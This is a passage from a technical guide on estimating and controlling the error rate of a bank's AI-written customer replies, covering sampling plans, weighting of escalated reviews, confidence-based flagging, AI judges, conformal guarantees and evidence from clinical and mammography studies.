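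If the bank calculates a separate 95% upper bound for each of ten groups, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 40%. To be at least 95% confident in all ten together, it can set each bound at 99.5%. For large groups, this raises the number of error-free reviews needed per group from 299 to 528. The zero-event formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* works at other confidence levels, while the rule of three is fixed at 95%.

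Doing 528 reviews in each of ten groups would cost the bank more than $21,000 a month. It will probably have to choose two or three groups where an error would be especially harmful or where customers are least likely to complain, and it should choose them before seeing any results.

### Errors that cluster

AI errors often have a common cause. Suppose every reply built on one template quotes an outdated fee. A random sample of 1,000 replies would have about a 4% chance of missing all the faulty ones if the bank had sent 300 of them, and a 73% chance if it had sent 30.

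In that case, reading a few replies from every template is more useful than enlarging the random sample. If a template is always wrong, two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors, and miss them independently, will both miss the fault only 4% of the time. Reading a few replies from every model version and language works the same way.

Clustering does not invalidate the upper bound if the bank draws individual replies at random from the whole month. It does if reviewers read groups of related replies and the bank counts each reply as independent evidence. Suppose they read 100 complete conversations with ten replies each, because this is quicker than opening 1,000 separate ones. Survey statisticians estimate the resulting loss of precision with the design effect:

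design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of replies per conversation and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same conversation. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 1,000 replies give about as much information as 270 chosen individually.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* addressed this problem in its comparison of review comments on 82 scientific papers. It calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers rather than individual pairs of comments, so that the intervals reflected differences between papers. The bank could resample whole conversations in the same way.

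Errors can also cluster in time. If a fault starts on the 20th and the bank has drawn its whole sample by the 10th, reviewers cannot find it. Drawing about 50 replies each working day avoids this without adding work.

### Combining random and escalated reviews

Suppose that in one month reviewers read all 5,000 flagged replies and report 480 errors, and read 1,000 random unflagged replies and report 4. Adding the results gives 484 errors in 6,000 replies, or about 8%. This is eight times the true error rate, because the bank read every flagged reply but only one in 95 of the others.

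To correct this, the bank should weight each reply by the inverse of its chance of being read.

| | Replies sent | Replies read | Errors reported | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 480 | 1 | 480 |
| Unflagged | 95,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 95 | 380 |

The weighted total is 860. Dividing it by the 80% catch rate gives 1,075 errors, or about 1.1% of all replies, which is close to the true 1,000. The upper bound is about 1.7%, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged replies. This calculation assumes reviewers are equally good at finding errors in both groups.

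*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weighting when testers deliberately pick some types of task more often than users would. The weighting works only if the testers know how their selection probabilities differ from those in real use. A supervisor who opens a reply because it looks odd can't give the probability of having picked it. The bank should correct any error the supervisor finds but leave the reply out of the estimate unless it was also in the random sample.

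### Adding automated scores

An automated checker can score all 95,000 unflagged replies at little cost, but its scores may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of human labels to correct them:

estimated error rate = average score for all outputs + average of (human label − score) in the sample

Suppose the checker marks 570 of the unflagged replies, or 0.6%, as wrong. People read 1,000 of these replies and report 4 errors, while the checker marks 5 of the same 1,000 as wrong, including 3 of the 4 that people reported. The checker therefore overstates the error rate by 0.1 percentage points in the sample, and the corrected estimate is 0.5%. The bank still has to divide that estimate by its reviewers' catch rate.

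Using the scores reduces the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate varies by chance, from 0.20 to about 0.17 percentage points. Reading roughly 300 more replies would have a similar effect. But if the checker had wrongly marked 15 correct replies in the sample instead of 2, the standard error would have been 0.40, double what it is without the scores. A common refinement avoids this by giving the scores less weight when they often disagree with people. With only four errors in the sample, the standard error is itself a rough estimate at best.

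The gain can be small even with thousands of automated judgements. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, used a different statistical model to combine human and automated judgements. Adding 5,000 automated judgements to 200 human labels narrowed the confidence interval only from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points, because the automated judge had a high false-positive rate.

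Li and colleagues report a much larger saving in a test on records of AI coding agents. They wanted to know when the chance of seeing a new type of failure had fallen below 10%. Testing took 3,045 sessions on average when every session had a true label. Prediction-powered inference needed only 896 true labels, but 8,943 sessions. Another method, which relied on the automated label when the judge's apparent confidence was high enough, needed 3,297 true labels, more than labeling every session did.

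The bank has far more unread replies than reviewers, so a method that uses more sessions but needs fewer labels would suit it. However, in their main set-up, Li and colleagues treated an AI model's labels as true, so the result does not show how much human reading the method would save.

A checker that finds no errors gives the bank nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The gate responded only to technical failures and fixed checks. A separate AI judge often recorded problems in these conversations, but the gate didn't use its notes.

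### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A manager needs a rule for deciding what to do with an estimate. Acceptance sampling, which factories developed for manufactured goods, provides one. Inspectors check a random sample from a batch and accept the batch if they find no more than a set number of defects.

The main international standard is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). ISO says it can also be used for records and administrative procedures. It would suit a batch of 10,000 letters that the bank generates overnight and can hold until someone has read the sample. If replies have already gone out, the bank can respond to a rejected batch only by issuing corrections.

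Any such rule carries a consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad batch, and a producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good one. If the bank accepts a batch only when all 299 sampled letters are correct, it accepts a batch with a 1% error rate about 5% of the time and rejects a batch with an error rate of only 0.1% about 26% of the time.

The bank's half-page test plan has the same problem. It sets a target error rate of 1%, samples 1,000 replies a month, and requires action if the upper bound exceeds 2%. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the bank acts when they report ten or more. When the true error rate is 2%, the bank fails to act in only about 4% of months. However, it also acts in about 28% of months when the true rate is on target at 1%.

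Reading 1,964 replies, and acting on 23 or more reported errors, would reduce both risks to about 5%. Grubbs's *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans* (1949) gives tables for choosing the sample size and the permitted number of defects together in this way. The bank should set the permitted number using the rate at which reviewers report errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for AI judges. It multiplies the tolerance by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, then adds the false-alarm rate to get the permitted reported rate. For the bank, with no false alarms, a 2% tolerance becomes a permitted reported rate of 1.6%.

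ISO's sampling plans are organised by acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defective items that the buyer considers acceptable. Under a limit of 1%, a batch with an error rate above 1% can still be accepted. The standard has separate tables for the consumer's risk, and a bank that wants to protect its customers should start with those tables.

The standard also has switching rules, which increase inspection when quality falls and allow less when it stays good. In the 1999 edition, inspectors moved to tightened inspection after rejecting two of five consecutive batches, and back to normal after accepting five in a row. The 2026 edition also lets inspectors skip some batches if quality is consistently good. Skipping batches of AI letters can be risky for a bank, because its model can change between batches.

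### Returning to full review after a defect

Replies to customers arrive continuously, without natural batches. For this kind of production, Harold Dodge proposed a continuous sampling plan in 1943, now called CSP-1. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its two steps:

1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction *f* of items. On finding a defect, go back to step 1.

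In the long run, the share of items inspected is

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

Suppose the bank requires 100 error-free replies in a row and then samples 5%. The table assumes that reviewers miss nothing and that the bank corrects every error they find before the reply goes out.

| True error rate | Average length of full review | Average length of sampling | Share reviewed | Error rate after review |
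|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 173 replies | 2,000 replies | 13% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | 463 replies | 800 replies | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 3,358 replies | 400 replies | 90% | 0.5% |

More errors get through when 2.5% of outputs are wrong before review than when 5% are, because at 5% the reviewers almost always read everything. The highest long-run average error rate after review is about 1.5%, which quality engineers call the average outgoing quality limit.

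That limit holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch 80% of errors and the true error rate is 5%, they read only 76% of the replies, and about 2% of replies still go out with an error. At higher error rates, the share of replies sent with an error has no fixed ceiling, because reviewers miss one error in five even when they read every reply. In its standard for continuous sampling, ASTM (2021), a standards organisation, defines a "checking inspection", in which the supplier samples items that have already been fully inspected to see how effective the inspectors were.

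The 1.5% limit also assumes that the error rate is stable and that errors are independent, which is often untrue of AI errors. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without a stable process, but a higher one. With the bank's settings, the formula in Hryniewicz gives 15.8%. Reaching that limit would require something like an adversary who sent bad replies whenever reviewers were only sampling, so real results should be much better, but the bank should still not promise anyone 1.5%.

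Other plans can guarantee the lower limit without a stable process. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes one that the US Census Bureau used to control errors in coding and punching cards. Adapted to the bank, the plan could have reviewers read one random reply from each successive block of 20 and count the blocks until they find a third error. If this takes at least 190 blocks, they start a new count. If it takes fewer, say 120, they read the next 70 blocks in full before starting again.

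With perfect reviewers, this keeps the long-run average error rate below 1.5%, whatever order the errors arrive in. Girshick warns that quality can still be very uneven, with many errors getting through in one stretch and few in another. Customers who write during a bad week can therefore face a higher error rate than the long-run average.

The practical weakness of Dodge's plan is that a single error triggers full review. A bank with a steady 1% error rate would keep switching between sampling and full review, and would read 13% of its replies although its nominal sampling rate is 5%. A later version, CSP-2, returns to full review only if inspectors find a second defect soon after the first, usually within the next *i* inspected items. It switches less often but protects less well when quality suddenly gets worse. CSP-3 adds some protection by requiring inspectors to check the four items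 after a defect.

The bank also needs enough staff for the bad months. Reading 90% of 100,000 replies would take 7,500 hours, which its three reviewers could not do. If it can't bring in more people, its realistic options are to switch the model off for the affected topic and have staff write the replies, or to let the replies wait.

### Looking at the results more than once

The upper bounds above are valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If a manager checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good, the real confidence is lower than 95%. Suppose the error rate is 1%, and the bank will approve the model if a sample of 299 outputs contains no errors. If the manager orders a new sample each time one contains an error, up to five in total, the chance of getting an error-free sample rises from 5% to about 22%.

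A simple remedy is to decide how many times to look and divide the 5% equally among those looks. With 12 looks in a year, each sample would need 546 error-free reviews, instead of 299, to give an upper bound of 1%. A companion standard, ISO (2005), provides sequential sampling plans, in which inspectors decide after each item whether to stop, using limits fixed beforehand.

Li and colleagues use a method that stays valid however often someone checks the results. It works like a series of bets in which a gambler starts with $1 and bets on each review that the error rate is below some value, such as 1%. If the rate is 1% or more, the game is at best fair, so the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If the money reaches $20, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

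For example, the bank could multiply the money by 1.005 after every correct reply and by 0.505 after every error. It would need 601 correct replies if it found no errors, and about 137 more for each error it found. Even with no errors, that is about twice the 299 replies needed for a fixed sample, but the manager can check every day and stop as soon as the money reaches $20.

Li and colleagues apply the method to the chance that the next output contains a type of failure nobody has seen before. This differs from the error rate, because an agent could fail often in familiar ways but rarely in new ones. The bank could use both figures, because reviewers who keep finding new kinds of error have probably not tested the model enough, even if its error rate is acceptable.

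### Starting again after a change

A sample gives evidence only about the system that produced the outputs in it. ISO designed its sampling scheme for items from one producer using one production process, and requires separate treatment if there are several. For AI outputs, a new model or a substantially different prompt is best treated as a new process.

Suppose the bank changes its model late in the month, and reviewers read 800 replies from the old version and 200 from the new one. If all 1,000 are error-free, the upper bound on the new model's error rate is 1.5%, based on its 200 replies, not the 0.3% that 1,000 would give. The bank should also retest any automated checker, because it may catch a different share of the new model's errors.

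After a change, the bank could hold the new model's replies and read all of them until 100 in a row are error-free, then read a larger sample than usual until it has enough reviews to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 1%. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, that takes 373 reviews without a reported error. The bank can hold replies for less time if it tests the new model on a random set of past questions before launch, but customers may ask different questions later.

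If the bank restarted its sample after every small edit to a prompt, it would never accumulate a large enough one. For a change that should affect only the greeting, it could run the old and new prompts on the same few hundred questions and have a person read the replies that differ in substance. If any fee, date or instruction in the replies has changed, the old sample should stop counting for that topic.

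New types of input make an old sample out of date even if the model stays the same. If the bank starts offering mortgages, its earlier reviews remain useful evidence about replies to card questions but provide almost none about mortgage replies. The mortgage replies should form a new group with its own sample.

The bank may not know that its model has changed. Badagi and colleagues warn that a provider can update a model without notice and change its behaviour across every prompt in an application. They recommend running prompt tests continuously. The bank could ask the provider to keep the version fixed, and it could also give the model the same 200 questions every night. An unexpected change in the answers would be a good reason to start a new sample the next morning.

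## Choosing which outputs to send to a reviewer

An escalation rule has to pick out likely errors before anyone has read the outputs. It uses signals, which are facts about an output that software can compute or staff can look up easily. Some signals indicate that an error is likely, and others that an error would do a lot of harm. The bank needs both kinds, because a reply about the proceeds of a house sale should be reviewed even if the model nearly always gets such replies right.

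### Fixed rules

A fixed rule flags any reply that meets a condition set in advance. The bank might flag every reply that mentions an amount over $10,000, states a deadline for disputing a payment, or goes to a customer whom staff have recorded as vulnerable, for example after a bereavement.

A rule that selects replies for review without using the model's confidence still works when the model is confident and wrong. Anyone can also read the rule, test it on old replies and explain it to an auditor.

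Fixed rules cover only the risks that someone foresaw. A rule that looks for the word "dispute" misses the customer who writes "I never bought this", and a rule for vulnerable customers misses those who never told the bank about their illness. Rules can also be a poor way to find errors. If 1% of replies about large amounts are wrong, the same rate as for all replies, reviewing them finds no more errors than reviewing the same number of random replies, although each error found matters more.

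### The model's own confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and software can turn these probabilities into a confidence score. The bank can also prompt the model to output a confidence percentage. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are correct.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested both kinds of score on models that judged which of two answers people would prefer. On one benchmark, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. For the much smaller Mistral-7B, the gap was 37 to 41 points. Both models were overconfident, and having them state their confidence in words didn't help much.

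Overconfident scores are less of a problem here because the bank only needs them to rank its replies. If wrong replies usually score lower than correct ones, the bank can flag the lowest-scoring 5%, even if all the scores are too high. Using a score threshold copied from another system is much riskier.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much the number of flagged outputs can depend on the set-up. Yorke used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. The eight set-ups differed in details such as whether the prompt contained examples or asked for reasoning first. Their accuracy against labels from human coders ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that referred every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up.

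The table compares two of the set-ups. The last column shows flag recall, calculated from the other figures by counting any difference from the human label as an error.

| Set-up | Flagged | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, unflagged answers | Flag recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% | About 65% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% | Under 3% |

The software took the score from one position in the output, and if the model reasoned first, that position could come before its final answer. The score may therefore have measured something other than confidence in that answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. A bank could easily make the same mistake after editing a prompt, and it wouldn't see it in its accuracy figures.

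### Disagreement between repeated answers

The bank can also ask the model the same question several times and flag the reply if the answers differ. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but the bank pays for several answers instead of one. Because the wording varies, software has to compare the substance, such as whether the answers give the same fee.

Disagreement between repeated runs is a good sign that the model is guessing, but checking for it can miss most errors. When Yorke ran the default set-up five times unchanged, only 5.4% of questions received more than one label. About 30% of the default set-up's labels differed from the human ones, so even if every question whose labels varied had a wrong label, reviewing those questions would catch less than a fifth of the errors.

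Varying the prompt finds more errors. The eight set-ups disagreed on 24.3% of questions, and flagging those would have found about 48% of the default set-up's errors. But on 191 questions, or 21% of those on which all eight set-ups agreed, the human coders gave a different label.

Some of the 191 may be coders' mistakes or questions that fit two topics. Still, agreement between runs of one model is weak evidence that the answer is right. If the bank gives its model an outdated fee table, the model will probably quote the same wrong fee every time.

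### A second model as judge

A second model can check each reply for material errors, including those that a confidence score can't show. For example, it can compare the fee in the reply with the bank's current price list.

The main risk is that the judge makes the same errors as the model it checks, because both learned from similar data or use the same outdated document. Suppose 300 of the bank's 1,000 errors come from an old fee table. A judge that uses the same table misses all 300 and flags 70% of the other 700, so its flag recall is 49%. If the bank tested the judge only on unrelated errors planted by staff, it would measure a recall of 70%.

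A judge from a different developer may help, but a separate, current source of facts probably helps more. The bank should test the judge on errors that people found in random samples. It also has to make the flag depend on the problems the judge records. In Zhang and colleagues' food-ordering agent, the judge often recorded problems, but the quality gate did not use its notes.

Model judges' confidence is also poorly calibrated. Jung and colleagues reduced this problem by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and using the agreement among its verdicts as the measure of confidence. This cut GPT-4-turbo's average calibration gap from 22 points to about 10.

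### Unfamiliar inputs

Software can flag new questions that are unlike any in the bank's tests. This is useful when the bank starts offering a new product, such as mortgages.

An unfamiliar question can still be easy, however. A model may correctly answer a customer who asks for branch hours in an unusual dialect. But it will give the wrong answer to a very familiar question about a fee if the fee changed yesterday and nobody updated the source.

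*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations build responsible-AI controls into working systems. It found that these controls, including monitors for changing data, rarely connect what they detect to human accountability. The bank should therefore name who responds to an alarm. A reviewer can deal with one odd question, but a sudden rise in questions about a new product should go to the manager who can order a new sample.

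### Complaints

A complaint reveals an error that the bank's other signals missed. One complaint about a fee can lead staff to search for every reply that quoted the same fee.

Complaints come too late to help the first customer affected, and they depend on customers noticing the error. If 5% of the 400 errors in unflagged replies lead to a complaint, the bank receives 20 complaints but can't tell whether they represent 400 errors or 40. The customers who complain may also differ from those who don't, for example in how well they write the bank's language. Complaints are useful for writing new fixed rules, but they don't give the bank a reliable estimate of the error rate.

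### Setting the threshold

Statisticians call the general approach selective prediction. The system handles an output automatically if its score reaches a threshold and passes it to a person otherwise. Coverage is the share of outputs handled automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Changing the threshold changes both, and the risk–coverage curve plots one against the other.

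The bank's flag can be read as one point on such a curve. The other rows below are assumed results at different thresholds.

| Replies flagged | Errors in them | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among the replies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00% | |
| 1,000 | 250 | 99% | 0.76% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 600 | 95% | 0.42% | 8.8% |
| 20,000 | 800 | 80% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 50,000 | 920 | 50% | 0.16% | 0.4% |

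With a useless signal, selective risk would stay at 1% at every threshold. The break-even rule uses the last column. Flagging 20,000 replies instead of 5,000 is worth the cost only if an average error costs more than $375.

Coverage and selective risk leave out what happens to the flagged replies. If *c* is coverage, *a* the share of unflagged replies that are correct, and *h* the share of flagged replies that are correct after review, then the share of all replies that are correct is

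*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

The bank's reviewers miss 120 of the 600 errors in flagged replies, so *h* is 97.6% and *R* is about 99.5%, provided reviewers add no errors.

### READY: similar accuracy, different review burdens

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues used this formula in *READY or Not* (September 2026) to compare 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audits. They work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, then gave one of four verdicts and stated its confidence.

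They split the cases in half. On the first half they chose a confidence threshold for each system that would make at least 81% of final verdicts correct with as little human review as possible. They then tested each threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system passed if the lower confidence bound on its share of correct verdicts was at least 76%. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of thresholds passed with this five-percentage-point margin and only 46% without it.

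| System | Accuracy without review | Ranking quality | Cases sent to a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | Passed |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | Passed |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | Failed |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | Passed only with full review |

Ranking quality (the AUROC) is the chance that a correct verdict has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence scores separated correct verdicts from wrong ones less well. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and ranking quality were almost unrelated.

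Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, which left few places to set a threshold. The Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and no threshold could separate the errors in that group from the correct verdicts. Each system was also wrong on between 16% and 26% of the half of its verdicts in which it was most confident.

The study's main weakness is that no reviewers took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a person would correctly resolve 90% of referred cases, regardless of which cases were referred. Referred cases are probably harder than average, and the assumption can determine whether a system passes. GPT-5.6-Luna would fail if reviewers resolved fewer than 89% of them correctly, while Sonnet 5 would still pass at 68%. The assumption also makes any target above 90% impossible to meet. Even at a target of 85%, every system had to send more than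 90% of cases to a person.

The single target of 76% accuracy also makes some comparisons misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its verdicts better. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's verdicts needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest available threshold gave an accuracy far above the target. A bank comparing models should look at several targets, including some close to the error rate it would accept, which is far below 24%.

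### Learning to defer

A confidence score shows whether the model is likely to be wrong, but not whether a reviewer would do better. Learning-to-defer methods train a system to choose between answering a case itself and passing it to a particular person or other decision-maker.

Suppose two replies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, so selective prediction would treat them alike. One quotes a fee that a reviewer can look up, so review cuts the chance to 1%. The other concerns a foreign tax rule that the bank's reviewers don't understand, and review cuts it only to 9%. If an error costs $100, the first review saves $9 on average and the second saves $1. With reviews at $4 each, the bank should send only the first reply to its usual reviewers.

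This is the break-even rule with a catch rate that varies by reply. To estimate that rate, the bank needs replies for which it knows the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. Most banks have reviewers' answers only for replies they already flag, so they would also have to send reviewers some unflagged ones.

The trained system's choices also depend on which reviewers are in its data. If the bank hires a tax specialist, the system should start sending tax questions to review. If an error in a reply would do great harm and no reviewer can improve the reply, the bank should bring in a specialist or stop the model from answering such questions.

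### Methods that guarantee an error rate

Some methods set the threshold so that a stated error rate holds for future outputs. They all start from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labelled right or wrong.

In conformal risk control, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe it, the user defines a loss for each output and a target α for the average loss. The method then picks the least strict setting that satisfies

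(*n* × average loss in the calibration set + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *n* is the size of the calibration set and *B* is the largest possible loss. The bank could count a loss of 1 when a reply contains a material error and goes out unflagged, and 0 otherwise. With 2,000 labelled replies and a target of 0.5%, the condition allows at most nine such errors in the calibration set, and the bank would flag as few replies as it could while staying within that limit.

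The guarantee requires that the loss never rise as the rule becomes stricter. The bank's loss meets this condition, because flagging more replies can't create an unflagged error. The error rate among unflagged replies can rise, however. If 10 of 1,000 unflagged replies are wrong and the bank then flags 100 of the correct ones, the rate rises from 1% to about 1.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise in this way. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such losses if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that adding or removing one calibration example hardly changes the result.

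The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. In a test on polyp images with a target loss of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits. A bank has only one calibration set, and its loss with that set could be above the target.

Jung and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for AI judges. Their method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates an exact upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with people, and it stops before the bound exceeds the limit. It uses cheap models first and passes a comparison to a stronger one only if their confidence is below the threshold. If no model's confidence is high enough, the method gives no verdict.

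The test used 500 labelled comparisons and allowed a 10% chance of missing the target. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits and gave verdicts on 55.7% of the pairs. A simpler method, which used the threshold at which GPT-4-turbo had reached 90% agreement in the calibration set, met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, the full method met the target in 91.0% of splits and gave verdicts on 63.2% of the pairs. A bank using this method would need people to review the pairs that received no verdict.

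This guarantee is about agreement with people, who can be wrong. If the bank's reviewers catch 80% of errors, a guaranteed reported error rate of 0.5% could mean a true rate above 0.6%. *CS-WCP* (2026) warns that a conformal guarantee doesn't establish that an AI judge is unbiased, accurate or suitable for autonomous decisions.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that earlier guarantees for AI judges covered only choices between two answers, and proposes a method for choices among more than two. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) presents a method that gives uncertain cases a second kind of evaluation before abstaining. The method's error rate stayed at or below the target in every test, but the paper leaves graded and subjective judgements to future work. A bank could ask an AI judge a yes-or-no question about material errors in a reply, but the bank would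 have to test the method on its own replies.

All these guarantees assume that future outputs resemble the calibration set, though some differences do little harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, the method still reached its target more than 90% of the time. But *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which guarantees failed after the data changed unless someone verified them again. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring for drift and recalculating the threshold when the drift exceeds a preset limit.

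A guarantee for all replies together can also hold when one topic has a high error rate. The bank's unflagged replies contain 400 errors, a rate of 0.42%, but if 200 of those errors were in the 2,000 replies about dispute deadlines, the error rate for that topic would be 10%. Some methods give a separate guarantee for each group, but each group then needs enough labelled replies of its own.

The bank would typically have to label about 800 unflagged replies to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of them are wrong. Showing that fewer than 0.5% are wrong would take about 22,000 labels, because that limit is much closer to the true rate of 0.42%.

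### The MASAI mammography trial

The best-known test of AI triage is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't detect them and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening wasn't more than 20% worse.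 AI-supported screening also detected a larger share of cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, without more false alarms. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

This is strong evidence that a good score can help a service decide how much human attention each case needs. However, a radiologist still read every low-risk scan, so the trial doesn't show that low-risk scans can go unread. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and the trial can't separate that benefit from the benefit of triage. For the bank, MASAI supports checking low-risk replies quickly and the others thoroughly, but it doesn't support leaving 95,000 replies unread.

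*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, from Norway, calculated that leaving low-risk scans (scores 1 to 5) unread would have cut the number of scans to read by 55.4% and missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had found, or 2.2%. That percentage does not account for cancers that screening itself missed.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version of the software gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but only 44.5% of the interval cancers. If the bank measures flag recall on errors that its staff have already found, the result may be far too high for the same reason. The software version also matters, since an older one gave its highest score to only 87.1% of the cancers found at screening.

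A more recent Spanish trial is closer to the bank's situation. According to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer, the trial covered 31,301 women and tested a strategy in which the AI system classified low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist. Standard double reading of the same women's scans ran in parallel, so people still read the scans that the AI strategy would have left unread, and the researchers could check what it missed. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a favourable result.

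### Estimating flag recall

The bank's reviewers report 480 errors in a month's flagged replies. That count doesn't show how good the flag is, because it would be the same whether the unflagged replies contained 100 errors or 10,000.

The bank therefore also needs its random sample of unflagged replies. The 4 errors reported in 1,000 of them scale up to about 380 in all 95,000, so the estimated flag recall is

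480 / (480 + 380) = about 56%

The sample is small, so true recall could be quite different from the estimate. At the upper bound for 4 errors in 1,000, the unflagged replies would contain about 870 errors that reviewers would report, and recall would be about 36%. At the lower bound, recall would be about 79%. True recall in this example is 60%.

| Errors that reviewers would report in unflagged replies | Flag recall |
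|---|---|
| About 130 (lower bound) | 79% |
| 380 (estimate) | 56% |
| About 870 (upper bound) | 36% |

A larger sample would narrow this range. If reviewers read 5,000 unflagged replies and reported 20 errors, estimated recall would still be 56%, but its lowest plausible value would rise to about 47%. The bank could collect those replies over five months, as long as the flag and the model stayed the same.

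The catch rate doesn't affect the calculation if it is the same in both groups, but reviewers expect errors in flagged replies and may read unflagged ones less carefully. If they catch 80% of errors in flagged replies but only 50% in unflagged ones, correcting for the difference lowers the estimated recall to 44%. The bank can reduce this problem by mixing flagged and unflagged replies in one queue and not showing reviewers which are which.

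The bank should draw this sample every month for as long as it uses the flag. It should also ask which signal might have caught each error in the sample. Three wrong dispute deadlines in the sample would be a good reason to add a fixed rule. The bank needs a later sample to test the new rule fairly, because the rule will catch the errors that inspired it.

### Thresholds that change when the queue grows

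Flagging can become less effective even when the risk score is sound. If reviewers fall behind, someone may raise the score at which the system flags a reply. The queue shrinks at once and customers wait less, but some replies that would have been flagged no longer are.

Suppose the bank raises the threshold so that it flags 1,000 replies a month instead of 5,000. On the assumed curve, flag recall falls from 60% to 25%, and 350 more errors a month go out unread. But the usual figures would improve. One in four flagged replies would contain an error, up from about one in eight, so each reviewer would find more errors per hour.

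The sample of unflagged replies would reveal the change only slowly. In a sample of 1,000, the expected number of reported errors would rise from about three to six, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The bank should therefore record every change to the threshold, the reason for it and who approved it. It should also track the share of replies flagged each day. A sudden fall in that share could mean that someone changed the threshold, or that a new prompt or model version changed the scores.

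If the bank flags fewer replies because the queue is too long, it should first stop flagging those where an error would do the least harm, and set a date for restoring the old threshold.

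## Checking that reviewers catch errors

Flagging a reply only sends it to a reviewer, who may still approve it with the error in it. The 80% catch rate assumed for the bank's reviewers may be far too high.

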